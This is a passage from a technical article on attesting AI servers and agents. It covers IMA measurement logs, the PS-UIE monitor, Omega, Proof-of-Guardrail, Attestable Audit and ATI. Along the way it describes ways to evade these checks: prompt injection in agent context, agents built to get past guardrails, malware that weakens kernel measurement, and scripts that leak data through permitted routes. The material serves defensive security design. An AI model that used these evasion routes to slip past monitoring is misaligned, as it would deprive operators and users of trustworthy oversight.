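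| Python files in model repositories | none | the Python files, config.json and the weights | |
| MCP servers | compiled programs, and start scripts that the kernel runs directly | the modules that those scripts load | servers on other machines |
| Skill files | compiled programs, and scripts that the kernel runs directly | SKILL.md, and scripts passed to an interpreter | instructions that the agent reads straight from a website |
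| GPU kernels | Triton's driver stubs | GPU binaries read from a cache or download folder | kernels that pass from compiler to driver in memory |
| Code held only in memory | none | none | commands that the model writes, and JIT-compiled machine code |

A cubin is only data to the CPU, so neither execution hook applies to it. In the earlier example of a host that altered a saved kernel cache, a read rule would have logged the altered file's hash.

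If a skill used curl to send a key file to a stranger, a read rule would record SKILL.md and an execution rule would record curl. But the log would not include curl's arguments, so the verifier could not learn where the agent sent the key. If SKILL.md were on the list of approved files, every entry would pass.

### The size and order of the log

A server with large AI libraries may open tens of thousands of files. At an assumed 200 bytes per entry, 20,000 files would produce a log of about 4 MB, which is manageable for a guest with enough memory for a language model. A coding agent that creates and reads files for weeks is harder to handle, because the log is in kernel memory and keeps growing.

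The changes for Linux 7.2 include an option, CONFIG_IMA_STAGING, to export and delete old log entries (Zohar, 2026, *integrity: subsystem fixes for v7.2*). Deleting entries does not change the register, so a verifier that receives only the remaining log can't reproduce the register's value. Either the guest has to save the deleted entries, or the verifier has to store the value from its last successful replay and continue from there. The guest can save the entries on the host's disk, since the replay would expose any alteration.

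Hashing also takes time. A read rule makes IMA hash a 16 GB model file before the server reads it, which is unnecessary if the weights are on a dm-verity disk that the launch evidence already covers. A "dont_measure" rule with that disk's identifier can exclude the disk. Excluding the image's disk too would leave mainly runtime-fetched files in the log, but operators should test this with the layered file system that containers use.

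The order of entries is unpredictable because a server's processes start at the same time and the timing of their file loads varies slightly. Two guests that ran the same code can end with different register values, so the verifier cannot keep a single reference value for the register. It has to replay each guest's log and then check the entries individually, in any order, as Keylime does.

This rules out a simpler arrangement in which a TPM releases a key only when the register has one expected value. Researchers have tried to make that arrangement possible. Mao and Chang (2025), in *PDRIMA*, cite a protocol by Sassu and colleagues that makes the value of IMA's register predictable. Sassu (2021) had earlier proposed adding a built-in policy with no read rules, but acknowledged that it gave a less accurate view of the system. On a server that runs Python, that policy would have left most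 of the code unmeasured.

### Files without a reference value

A verifier has no approved hash for a log file, a database, a user's document or a kernel that the guest has just compiled. The IMA documentation recommends excluding logs and databases by their security labels. But an attacker can hide code in any excluded location, so the rule should exclude as little as possible. Only programs that never run code from that location should read it.

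Installed packages are easier, because an operator can take reference values from the RECORD files of approved wheels without running anything. However, pip normally compiles each module to bytecode during installation, and Python then reads the bytecode instead of the source file. By default the bytecode file includes the source file's modification time, so its hash differs from one installation to the next. Installing with "--no-compile" and setting PYTHONDONTWRITEBYTECODE=1 makes Python read the source files, whose hashes are in RECORD, but startup becomes somewhat slower.

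The log still has some value for code that no one could know in advance, such as a program an agent writes, because an investigator can later search it for the hash of a known malicious file. But before releasing a key, the verifier has to decide whether to accept unknown hashes, and accepting them all would defeat the purpose of the check.

### Several containers and one kernel

IMA keeps one log for the whole guest. If two containers each have a file called /usr/bin/python3, the verifier can tell the files apart by their hashes but cannot tell which container ran which file. Bottomley argued that parts of a system that distrust each other need separate logs and registers, so that a verifier can replay each log independently. Mao and Chang list research versions of IMA that split both the logs and the registers by container.

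Confidential Containers already reduces the problem by giving each pod its own virtual machine, and the containers in a pod normally belong to one customer. With a vTPM, an operator can also run each container under a different user and write rules that direct each user's entries to a different PCR. The entries would still share a log, but the register number would show which container they came from. TDX has only four runtime registers, so it could separate few containers this way.

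All of these records depend on the guest's kernel. The launch digest identifies the kernel that started, but an attacker who takes control of it later can make it skip measurements. Even malware that has only root rights may be able to weaken IMA without exploiting a flaw in the kernel:

- Some kernels let root replace the IMA policy while the system runs. Two kernel changes from August 2026 address this by recording attempts to write new rules and the text of the policy that takes effect. Operators can also require a signature on any new policy.
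- Root can load a kernel module from a memory buffer, which IMA does not measure. Setting module.sig_enforce on the measured command line makes the kernel refuse unsigned modules.

IMA offers some protection even against an attack on the kernel. If the attack comes from a file that the policy covers, IMA extends the register with the file's hash before the file runs, and nobody can undo that extension. An attack that arrives in a network request leaves no hash of itself, and from then on the compromised kernel controls what goes into the log. Preventing that control requires moving the check out of the guest kernel, as the research design PS-UIE does for executable files.

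## Checking executables from outside the guest kernel: PS-UIE

IMA's records are only as trustworthy as the guest kernel that makes them. *PS-UIE* (Mao and Chang, 2026) moves the checks out of Linux and into a small monitor in a more privileged part of the confidential VM. The design, Privilege-Separated User-space Integrity Enforcement, is a prototype for AMD SEV-SNP. Before Linux lets a program or library run, the monitor hashes its code, approves or refuses it, and records the result in its own log.

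### A more privileged layer in the same guest

SEV-SNP adds four virtual machine privilege levels (VMPLs) to the processor's existing separation between the kernel and the programs it runs. VMPL0 is the most privileged and VMPL3 the least. For every 4 KB page of guest memory, the hardware stores separate read, write and execute permissions for each level and checks them at every access. Asad and colleagues explain that software can grant permissions to less privileged levels but cannot increase its own. A Linux kernel at VMPL1 therefore has full control over its programs but cannot read a page reserved for VMPL0.

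According to the Linux kernel documentation's *AMD Memory Encryption*, the software at VMPL0 is usually a Secure VM Service Module (SVSM), which provides services such as a vTPM to the rest of the guest. AMD's *Secure VM Service Module for SEV-SNP Guests* (2026) specifies that the host loads the SVSM as part of the initial guest image, so the launch digest covers it. No less privileged level can access the SVSM's memory.

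A verifier also needs proof that the vTPM's key belongs to this SVSM. The SVSM therefore requests a hardware report for VMPL0 that includes this value:

report data = SHA-512(nonce || list of services)

The nonce is a random number from the verifier, and the list includes the vTPM's public key. Linux can't request such a report for a key of its own, because that takes the key for VMPL0 requests, which the SVSM erases from the memory that Linux can read.

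Not every SEV-SNP guest has an SVSM. In a simpler setup, Linux itself runs at VMPL0, which leaves no more privileged level for a monitor. If a cloud provider supplies its own VMPL0 software, the provider would have to add the monitor.

### Loading one library

Take the earlier plugin, which consists of a compiled library, fast.so, and a Python module, helper.py. When Python loads fast.so under PS-UIE, the steps are:

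1. Python requests an executable mapping of fast.so from Linux.
2. Before Linux creates the mapping, code that Mao and Chang added to the kernel intercepts the request. It notes the type of event, the file's role (a shared library), its identity, and the location of its executable bytes.
3. Linux sets a "call pending" flag in memory that the SVSM can read, and pauses. The host then runs the SVSM.
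4. The monitor, which is part of the SVSM, reads the executable parts of fast.so from the guest's memory and hashes them.
5. It looks for the event, role and hash in its policy. It checks the rules that deny files and those that allow them, and applies a default action if none match.
6. It adds a record to its log and extends a vTPM register.
7. Linux receives the decision and either creates the mapping or returns an error to Python.

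The value that extends the register in step 6 is a hash of the whole record:

record hash = Hash(event details || file details || result)

The untrusted host takes part in step 3 because it decides when each part of the guest runs. It could return to Linux without running the SVSM, but the SVSM clears the flag when it finishes, so Linux can repeat the call if the flag is still set. The decision is passed in encrypted processor state, so the host can delay a library but cannot approve it.

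PS-UIE checks two other ways for a file's code to become executable. When Linux starts a program, the monitor checks both the program and its dynamic loader, which finds the program's libraries. Mao and Chang call this loader a "program interpreter", but it is not a script interpreter such as Python. If a program maps a file as data and later makes it executable, the monitor checks the file at the later step.

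The hash in step 4 covers only machine code, whereas IMA hashes the whole file. An operator therefore can't take reference values from a Python package's RECORD file and has to compute them separately. The narrower hash also leaves out a library's data, so it would normally stay the same if an attacker changed only the web address to which the library sends its logs.

To check the guest later, a verifier sends a nonce and receives the log, the current policy's details and a signed register value. Linux passes these on but can't alter them without the verifier noticing. Mao and Chang use register 16, which a standard TPM reserves for debugging and lets ordinary software reset. The SVSM has to block such resets, or malware with root rights could clear the register and rebuild its value to match a forged log.

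### The signed policy and its updates

Each rule in a PS-UIE policy combines an event, a role, a hash and a decision. Apple's trust cache is also a list of approved hashes, but it stays fixed while a server runs. PS-UIE can replace its list without restarting the guest.

The guest starts without a policy, and at first the monitor measures programs but blocks nothing. A trusted third party, which could be the customer's own security team, compares the measurements with its reference values. If the measurements are acceptable, it signs a package containing the policy and the register value it has just checked. The monitor installs the policy only if the register still has that value.

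This ties the policy to a guest that the signer has examined. But as with IMA, the register's value depends on the loading order, so two guests with the same software may need separate packages. The value also no longer matches if another library loads before the package arrives.

Each package also has an epoch, a number that prevents a return to an older policy. Suppose the policy with epoch 7 allows version 1 of fast.so, and the developer then finds a flaw in it. The update goes like this:

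1. The signer reviews version 2 and computes the hash of its executable parts.
2. It signs a package with epoch 8 that allows version 2 and no longer allows version 1.
3. Linux passes the package to the monitor, which checks the signature, epoch and register value.
4. The monitor installs the new policy and records the change in its log.
5. The next time a program loads version 2, the monitor allows it.

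If an attacker resends the old package, its signature is still valid, but the monitor rejects it because its number, 7, is lower than the current 8. The launch digest and image digest stay the same throughout. The verifier learns of the update from the log and the new epoch, so the operator doesn't need to build a new image, as they would after changing a pinned fetch.

The epoch check may fail after a restart if the monitor cannot store the last epoch number. Mao and Chang built their prototype on COCONUT-SVSM, an open-source SVSM. Its vTPM initially kept no state between boots, according to KVM Forum's *COCONUT SVSM on KVM*. The project's developers were due to present progress on a persistent vTPM in KVM Forum's *COCONUT SVSM* (2025). A verifier should therefore itself check the epoch and refuse any guest that runs an old policy.

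Withdrawing a rule also does not stop code that is already running. The monitor checks fast.so when it becomes executable, so a server that loaded version 1 under epoch 7 can keep using it. The operator has to restart the server after the update.

### What the checks cost

Mao and Chang tested the prototype on a server with a 64-core AMD EPYC 7763 processor and 256 GB of memory. The guest ran Ubuntu 20.04 with Linux 6.5. They compared an unprotected guest with one that only measured files, one that also enforced a policy, and one that added a "fast path". The executable files ranged from 4 KB to 1 MB. The table shows the time each operation took as a multiple of its time in the unprotected guest.

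| Operation | With enforcement | With enforcement and the fast path |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a 4 KB program | 1.11 | 1.08 |
| Starting a 1 MB program | 9.19 | 8.49 |
| Loading 1 shared library | 1.71–3.29 | 1.22–1.98 |
| Loading 16 shared libraries | 2.54–2.60 | 1.30–1.33 |

Measuring without enforcement slowed program starts by 1.08 times at 4 KB and 8.50 times at 1 MB, so most of the delay comes from measuring the file, not applying the policy. Linux normally reads parts of a program only when it needs them, but the monitor must first hash all of the program's machine code. These delays occur only when code starts or loads. PS-UIE does not recheck an approved library each time the program calls it.

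The fast path uses a Bloom filter, a compact summary of a set that shows whether an item is definitely not in the set or may be in it. The monitor gives Linux a read-only filter made from the policy, and Linux immediately refuses any file that the filter shows is not in the policy. Every other file goes to the monitor, so a faulty filter can never approve a file.

The fast path therefore speeds up only refusals of unknown files. A healthy server loads mostly approved libraries, so an operator should plan with the figures for enforcement alone. The fast path also makes investigations harder, because the monitor can't log an attempt that Linux refused without contacting it.

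Machine-learning libraries are far larger than the files in this test. *MiniTensor* (2026) lists the PyTorch 2.8.0 package at 887.9 MB and TensorFlow 2.20.0 at 620.7 MB. These sizes overstate how much the monitor must hash, because it hashes only code that runs on the CPU. According to NVIDIA, GPU kernels make up most of the size of libraries written for its processors, and the CPU treats those kernels as data.

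A rough extrapolation gives an idea of the cost. Assume that starting a program without PS-UIE takes 1 millisecond, and that a server's libraries contain 200 MB of CPU code:

extra time for 1 MB = (9.19 − 1) × 1 ms ≈ 8.2 ms
extra time for 200 MB ≈ 200 × 8.2 ms ≈ 1.6 seconds

If eight worker processes each load the libraries and the monitor hashes them every time, the hashing takes about 13 seconds of processor time in total, some of which may overlap. That would be tolerable for a server that already takes a minute or more to start, but less so for an agent that starts a new Python process for every small task. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the 1 MB that Mao and Chang tested and applies a figure for starting programs to loading libraries, so an operator would need to measure a real server.

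### Code that needs no execute permission

Like IMA's execution rules, PS-UIE misses code that an interpreter reads as text. The monitor checks fast.so but never receives a request about helper.py. PS-UIE also would not have stopped the credential stealer in the March LiteLLM releases.

PS-UIE covers even fewer scripts than those rules because it does not check a script that a user starts directly with "./script.py". It also does not check skill files. An operator could record Python modules and skill files by running IMA alongside PS-UIE with a rule for file reads.

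PS-UIE is not designed to check GPU code either, so it would not detect an altered GPU kernel in a cache. It would catch an altered Triton driver stub, because the stub is a shared library. But it would also refuse a stub the server had just compiled, unless the policy already contained its hash. The same applies to any program a coding agent compiles.

Programs can also generate machine code directly in memory, with no corresponding file. PS-UIE does not let such memory become executable, because there is no approved file to compare it with. This blocks a common way of injecting malware, but it also blocks JIT compilation on the CPU. Node.js normally compiles JavaScript this way, so MCP servers started with npx might have to run in Node.js's slower mode without JIT.

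Mao and Chang describe this refusal for memory that a program writes to first and then makes executable. Linux can also provide memory that is writable and executable from the start, so an operator should confirm that the guest blocks that as well.

### Depending on the kernel's reports

The monitor can check a library only if Linux sends a request. Mao and Chang assume that the code they added to the kernel always sends one. The launch digest can show that the guest started with that code, but not that the code still works. Linux controls the tables that set memory permissions for its own programs, so an attacker who takes over the kernel can make memory executable without sending a request, and the monitor's log would show nothing unusual.

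Even so, this attacker could not approve a file in the monitor's name, install an unsigned policy or change earlier log records. *COKEMON* (Thorens and Shinde, 2026) describes a similar limit for isolated monitors that store a kernel's event logs. The kernel's reports are accurate until an attacker compromises the kernel, and the entries logged before then can help an analyst trace the attack up to that point.

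PS-UIE's clearest advantage over IMA is against malware that has root rights but does not yet control the kernel. On some systems, such malware can replace IMA's policy, whereas replacing PS-UIE's policy requires a valid signature. However, the malware may be able to take control of the kernel by loading a malicious kernel module, which PS-UIE does not check. Mao and Chang cite another design, VMPL-KMI, that checks kernel modules from VMPL0 and then uses the hardware's page permissions to protect their code from changes. They describe no such protection for the programs and libraries that PS-UIE approves, so a compromised kernel could also alter fast.so after it passes the check.

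The hardware could support a stricter version, because each page has a separate execute permission for each VMPL. A monitor at VMPL0 could keep memory non-executable for all less privileged levels until it had approved the contents. An attacker would then gain nothing by skipping the request, but the monitor would have to manage permissions for every page of code.

*The Road to Trust* (2024) avoids relying on the kernel in another way. Its design, NestedSGX, treats the guest's operating system as untrusted and uses VMPLs to create enclaves, which are protected areas for selected code. The developer has to decide which code belongs inside an enclave, so enclaves are better suited to a small program that handles keys than to a Python server with many libraries.

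## Attesting an agent whose parts change: Omega and Proof-of-Guardrail

PS-UIE can accept new files while a guest runs, but only after someone signs their hashes. An agent platform may load a different model, prompt or tool for each task, often from companies that do not trust one another. Omega, a research design from December 2025, measures each part as it loads and gives the user the full list. Proof-of-Guardrail, from March 2026, measures only a public program that surrounds the agent and treats the agent as secret input.

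### Omega's layers and registry

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system that runs many agents in one confidential VM on AMD SEV-SNP, with an NVIDIA H100 GPU in confidential mode. The agents share a VM because each confidential VM takes about 18 seconds to boot and AMD's hardware allows only about 500 per server.

Omega uses the same privilege levels as PS-UIE to separate its parts:

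- VMPL0 holds a small trusted monitor, based on COCONUT-SVSM, which provides the vTPM and sets the memory permissions of the other levels.
- VMPL1 holds the platform software, which controls the GPU, storage and network, and an orchestrator that starts agents and checks their actions.
- VMPL2 holds the agents and the service that runs the language model.

Each agent runs in its own sandbox, called a trustlet, with no direct access to the network or disk. It must go through the platform to call a tool, query the model or contact another agent, so it cannot run "pip install" against PyPI directly. Its code comes from a registry, where providers deposit agent images, policies and LoRA weights (small files that adapt a general model to one job). The orchestrator fetches these parts and checks them before it starts the agent.

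The measurements begin with the monitor, which the launch digest covers. The monitor loads the firmware, which loads the platform. Omega hashes each component as it loads, extends the vTPM with the hash, and compares it with a reference value stored in the monitor. If a hash does not match, the boot stops.

### Hashing only what was added

A full attestation for every agent action would take too long, so Omega reuses earlier measurements. Bodea and colleagues call this differential attestation. It works as follows:

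1. The user sends a random number. Omega returns a hardware report that includes this number, a hash of the GPU's own attestation report and a hash of a fresh public key. It also returns the GPU's report and the vTPM's measurements.
2. The user checks all of this and agrees on an encryption key with Omega for later requests.
3. When a user first calls an application, Omega fetches its code, model, LoRA weights and policy. It hashes each part and keeps the hashes in protected memory.
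4. After each run, Omega hashes the user's input, the user's policy and the result. It combines these with the saved hashes and a new random number from the user, and returns the report with the result.

In Bodea and colleagues' measurements, attestation took 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 for the model, 1.6 for the agent and about 0.2 for the input and output. If these steps run one after another, the delays are:

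| Request | What Omega has to attest | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The first on a new machine | platform, model, agent, input and output | 25.7 s |
| The first to another agent with the same model | agent, input and output | 1.8 s |
| A later one to the same agent | input and output | 0.2 s |

If a provider rebuilds its agent image during the March LiteLLM attack and the new image contains version 1.82.8, the agent's hash changes while the platform and model hashes stay the same. A user with reference values for every part can see which part changed and who it belongs to.

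The saved hashes are in ordinary memory at VMPL1, where an agent at VMPL2 cannot alter them. But VMPL1 also contains Linux and a Python orchestrator. An attacker who took over VMPL1 could change the hashes, and the vTPM would still show the genuine software that booted.

Bodea and colleagues analyzed the protocol with Tamarin, a program that proves properties of security protocols. They proved that if a user accepts the final report, the result came from a genuine Omega instance that ran the requested application, model and policy. The proof holds even if an attacker can read, change and drop any network message. It assumes secure channels to the registry and sound hardware reports, and it does not cover the prototype's code.

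Omega treats every part as untrusted until it has been measured, then assumes the part behaves as it should. The paper lists attestation as the defence against backdoored models and poisoned tools. Measurement stops a bad part only if somebody has already rejected its hash.

### What Omega's tests covered

The prototype does not yet isolate the privilege levels from one another, although the design depends on that isolation. Bodea and colleagues tested it without the isolation or the measured boot. They estimated the overhead this left out from the time the processor needs to switch levels, and put it at no more than 0.03% of an agent's running time. The estimate is plausible, but no test has shown that the finished system would confine a hostile agent.

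The researchers measured speed using the Llama 3.1 8B model on WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of ordinary websites. Omega took 5–20% less time per step than a setup with one confidential VM per agent, and on average 36% more time than ordinary containers with an unprotected GPU. These figures exclude hashing time. An agent started about 181 times faster than a confidential VM boots.

A second experiment tested the policies that the orchestrator enforces. A policy can list the permitted tools and their arguments, limit the number of calls, or require the user's confirmation. The researchers planted malicious instructions in the agent's context, such as an instruction to buy a second guitar when the agent was buying one. Across five kinds of attack, 90–100% of attempts succeeded without a policy and none did with one. For the attack that tried to make the agent transfer too much money,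 the policy required the user's confirmation first.

The perfect score partly reflects the test's design, because the researchers wrote a policy to suit each attack, whereas an operator has to write policies before knowing what an attacker will try. Blocking the bad call also did not always let the model complete the task. GPT OSS 120B, the strongest of three models tested, made the correct tool call for 99% of prompts in normal use, 71.2% with planted instructions, and 81% with planted instructions and an active policy.

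Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, count Omega among the more complete designs for confidential agents, but say it does not fully solve the problems of keeping evidence fresh and tracing a result through a long chain of agents that delegate to one another.

### Measuring only the wrapper

Proof-of-Guardrail addresses a different kind of dishonesty, in which a developer advertises a guardrail (a program that checks an agent's messages and actions) but does not run it. Users cannot inspect the agent to find out, because its prompts and code are the developer's trade secrets.

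Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, put the guardrail into a public wrapper program. The hardware measures the wrapper, and only then does the wrapper load the private agent. For each response, the user can receive a signed document with two values:

m = measurement of the wrapper, including the guardrail
d = Hash(question || response)

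The user computes the expected *m* from the public code and *d* from the conversation, then compares both with the values in the document. The agent arrives after the measurement, so it does not affect *m*.

Suppose a developer's agent gives cautious financial advice on Monday, and on Tuesday the developer rewrites its prompt to promote a cryptocurrency. The value *m* is the same on both days. The user learns that both answers came from an agent behind the same guardrail, but nothing about the new prompt. Attestation would have to close this gap for packages and model files, but here the gap is deliberate because the developer wants to keep the agent secret and be free to change it.

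Jin and colleagues built a prototype with OpenClaw on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's isolated virtual machines. Amazon's hypervisor measures the enclave, so the user has to trust the host, a requirement that confidential VMs are meant to avoid. Inside the enclave, OpenClaw can reach a language model only through a local proxy, where the guardrail checks inputs, tool calls and outputs. The model, GPT-5.1, runs outside the enclave, so the user has to decide whether to trust its provider.

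In a demonstration on the messaging service Telegram, the agent could request a signed document for its own answer. This version left the question out of *d*, so the document does not show what the agent was answering. Without the question, the meaning of an answer that begins with "No" can be unclear.

### What the guardrail proof leaves open

The experiments mostly tested whether the cryptography worked. Jin and colleagues changed a line of the guardrail's code 10 times, a byte of the signed document 100 times and the response 100 times, and verification correctly failed every time. Running in the enclave made the guardrails and responses 25–38% slower. Signing added about 98 milliseconds per document, and verifying one took 5 milliseconds. The enclave needed a larger machine, which was still cheap at 19 cents an hour but cost 18.5 times as much as the small server used for comparison.

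The guardrails themselves were much less reliable. Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe, missed 46% of unsafe messages (recall 0.54), and 41% of the messages it flagged were harmless (precision 0.59). The missed messages would still come with a valid attestation document.

Jin and colleagues warn against treating proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety, because a dishonest developer can study the public guardrail and design an agent to get past it. They recommend that users accept proofs only for guardrails that the community considers best practice, since few users can judge a guardrail themselves.

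Proof-of-Guardrail also warns that the unmeasured agent may be able to bypass the guardrail if it can run arbitrary commands in the enclave. It suggests loading only prompts, and no programs, from the developer.

### Knowing the parts or knowing the boundary

The two designs give a verifier different grounds for trust:

| | Omega | Proof-of-Guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Main party it guards against | the cloud operator | the agent's developer |
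| What the evidence identifies | platform, agent, model, policies, input and result | wrapper, guardrail, response and usually the question |
| If the developer changes the agent | the report contains a new hash | the measurement stays the same |
| What the verifier has to judge | every part | the wrapper and its guardrail |

Measuring every part suits an agent with a stable set of tools. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes including all of a session's tools and skill files in the initial measurement, so that a single report shows exactly which tools the agent has. It also describes a "composition problem": parts that are harmless alone can be harmful together. For example, a tool that reads files and a tool that sends email may each pass review, but an agent with both can send private files to a stranger. A design that measures the parts therefore also needs limits on how they are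 combined, and Omega's policies can forbid such a combination.

Verifying the boundary suits parts that change often or must stay secret. The verifier must then be sure that every route out passes through the boundary and that nothing inside can alter it, for example when a guest enforces its own firewall. *Sharing is caring* (2026) puts the boundary below the guests, in firmware. Its design, MICA, has the firmware enforce rules about which confidential VMs may communicate, and attests the VMs as a group. The prototype uses Arm's confidential-computing design, and processors that support it are not yet widely available.

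A third approach attests what an agent does. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu et al., 2026) describes AEGIS, a system for research computing clusters. It watches an agent's requests to the kernel and sends signed records to a verifier, which compares them with a list of permitted files, network addresses and tools. With a one-second reporting interval, AEGIS usually detected the test attacks in under a second and could then suspend the job. That limits a large theft of data, but an agent can leak a password in its first request. The design also assumes that the cluster's operator is honest.

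### Code the agent writes for itself

If a user asks an agent to total the refunds in a customer file, the agent may write a short Python script, run it and delete it. A verifier cannot have a reference value for the script, because the script did not exist when the agent started. A value from an earlier run would not help, since the model may write a different script for the same job. *Sandlock* (2026), which describes a sandbox for such code, notes that one task may run generated snippets and other commands dozens of times a minute.

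A log of script hashes, like IMA's log of files, would help only in a later investigation. Omega's report would list the agent, model, policies, input and result, but not the script. An auditor might recover the script from Omega's log of model requests if the log keeps the full text of the replies. The script runs under the same limits as the agent. It has no network connection of its own, and if it makes the agent send an email, the orchestrator checks the call against the policy. For self-written code, Omega therefore relies on its boundary, which the prototype does not yet fully implement.

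The boundary cannot show that the script is correct. If the script adds the refunds wrongly, the wrong total will still come with a genuine report. The script may also leak data through a permitted route, for example by hiding customer names in an email to an approved address.

An advantage of Proof-of-Guardrail is that the guardrail can read a script in the model's reply before the agent runs it. But the script then runs in the same enclave as the guardrail and the server that requests signed documents. Unless something separates them, the script could send that server a response the guardrail never checked and receive a valid document for it. Accepting only prompts from the developer would not fully prevent this, since the measured agent software could still run scripts that the model writes. The scripts need a separate sandbox with no access to the guardrail or the server.

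*Sandlock* recommends dividing a task into stages with different limits. One stage reads untrusted web pages or files but has no network access, and another has network access but never receives the untrusted content. In the refund example, the script could read the customer file in a closed sandbox, and measured code outside the sandbox would pass on the output only if it was a number. A verifier could then approve the sandbox and that check without knowing the script. A malicious script could still encode a little data in the number, but not the whole file.

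An operator can also reduce the amount of code that needs such treatment by making installed skills read-only. *Dynamic Malicious Skills in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that only one of 300 harmless skills changed its own code when run. Of 15,067 skills with scripts, 11 had instructions that required such a change. None of the cases examined by hand altered a skill's main logic. An agent can therefore usually keep its approved skills fixed and write new programs only in a separate workspace.

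### Certifying an audit when the hash means nothing

A verifier may also lack a useful reference value because a script's owner keeps the script secret. The owner can supply a hash, but the verifier cannot tell from it what the script does. As a remedy, the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes auditing the code inside protected hardware and tying the result to the code's hash, which reveals nothing about the code.

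Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, works this out in detail. For a secret script on a machine that uses IMA, the steps are:

1. The owner gives the script to an auditor, a publicly available program that runs in protected hardware.
2. The auditor hashes the script and runs a published set of tests on it. The hardware signs a certificate that covers the hash, the test settings and the verdicts.
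3. The owner deploys the script, and IMA records its hash when it runs, provided that the policy covers scripts.
4. The verifier checks that the certificate came from the genuine auditor and that its hash matches the one in the IMA log.

If the script's hash is *s*, the verifier combines two statements:

certificate: *s* passed these tests
IMA log: *s* ran on this machine

A compiled program needs another step to link its source code to its binary, because the two have different hashes. A second public program, the attestable builder, compiles the source in protected hardware and certifies which binary it produced.

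The certificate is only as reliable as the tests. Imamura's prototype runs a syntax check and Bandit, which scans Python code for insecure patterns. Bandit would probably pass a Python version of the line that made postmark-mcp steal email, since adding a blind-copy address is normal for an email program. An owner can also run many audits and show only the favourable ones, so Imamura advises verifiers to specify the tests they require.

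The audit may also miss code that the script loads later. Imamura's example is a shared library on the machine, which can change while the audited program stays the same. An unpinned package would cause the same problem. The machine has to measure such code separately.

The prototype generates certificates inside an Intel SGX enclave but does not test the whole chain up to a running script. The certificates also depend on the hardware's signing keys staying secret. Imamura cites TEE.fail, an attack that extracts such keys with less than $1,000 of equipment, and recommends that a neutral party host the auditor so that nobody with a reason to cheat has physical access to it.

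In principle, a guest could send an agent's new script to the auditor and run it only if the certificate is satisfactory. This would give the verifier some evidence about previously unseen code. But in Imamura's design, the auditor issues certificates before deployment. An agent that writes dozens of scripts a minute would have to wait for each audit, and the tests would have to be good enough to justify the wait.

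### Comparing an agent's configuration in ATI

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) addresses agents that send requests to other organisations. ATI checks an agent's identity, its permissions and whether it still has its approved setup. Before the model runs, ATI compares the model in use, a particular tool and a hash of the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) with approved versions.

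The researchers tested ATI in a simulation of eight organisations, with the attack trials involving two of them. They ran most of the 14 attacks 75 times each, using five models and five wordings, and had a panel of other models judge the results. The three attacks on the agent's setup changed most clearly when they added the setup check:

| Attack | Stopped before the check | Stopped with the check |
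|---|---|---|
| Another model replaces the approved one | 0% | 100% |
| A poisoned tool replaces the approved one | 81% | 100% |
| An attacker changes the system prompt | 27% | 100% |

With all of ATI's blocking checks on, the share of attacks stopped rose from 43% to 84%. The researchers inferred some of the results behind these figures from how the checks work. For the 11 attacks that they ran in every configuration, the share rose from 40% to 80%. Instructions hidden in the data that an agent reads succeeded about half the time with or without ATI, which was not designed to stop them. The checks took about 174 microseconds per request, excluding the time to hash the system prompt.

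These results do not show that ATI can detect altered code. Nguyen and Husain say the simulation measures no binaries, containers or host machines. It identifies the tool by its module and function names, so a malicious line added inside the function would probably go undetected. The setup check also runs in the same process as the agent. In the software the researchers released separately, the machine running the agent reports the agent's setup to the other organisation, so an attacker who controls that machine can falsify the report.

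Hardware attestation could make those reports harder to forge, as Nguyen and Husain acknowledge. It would not extend the comparison to code the agent writes itself. Writing and running a new script doesn't change the agent's model, tools or system prompt, so its setup still matches the approved one.
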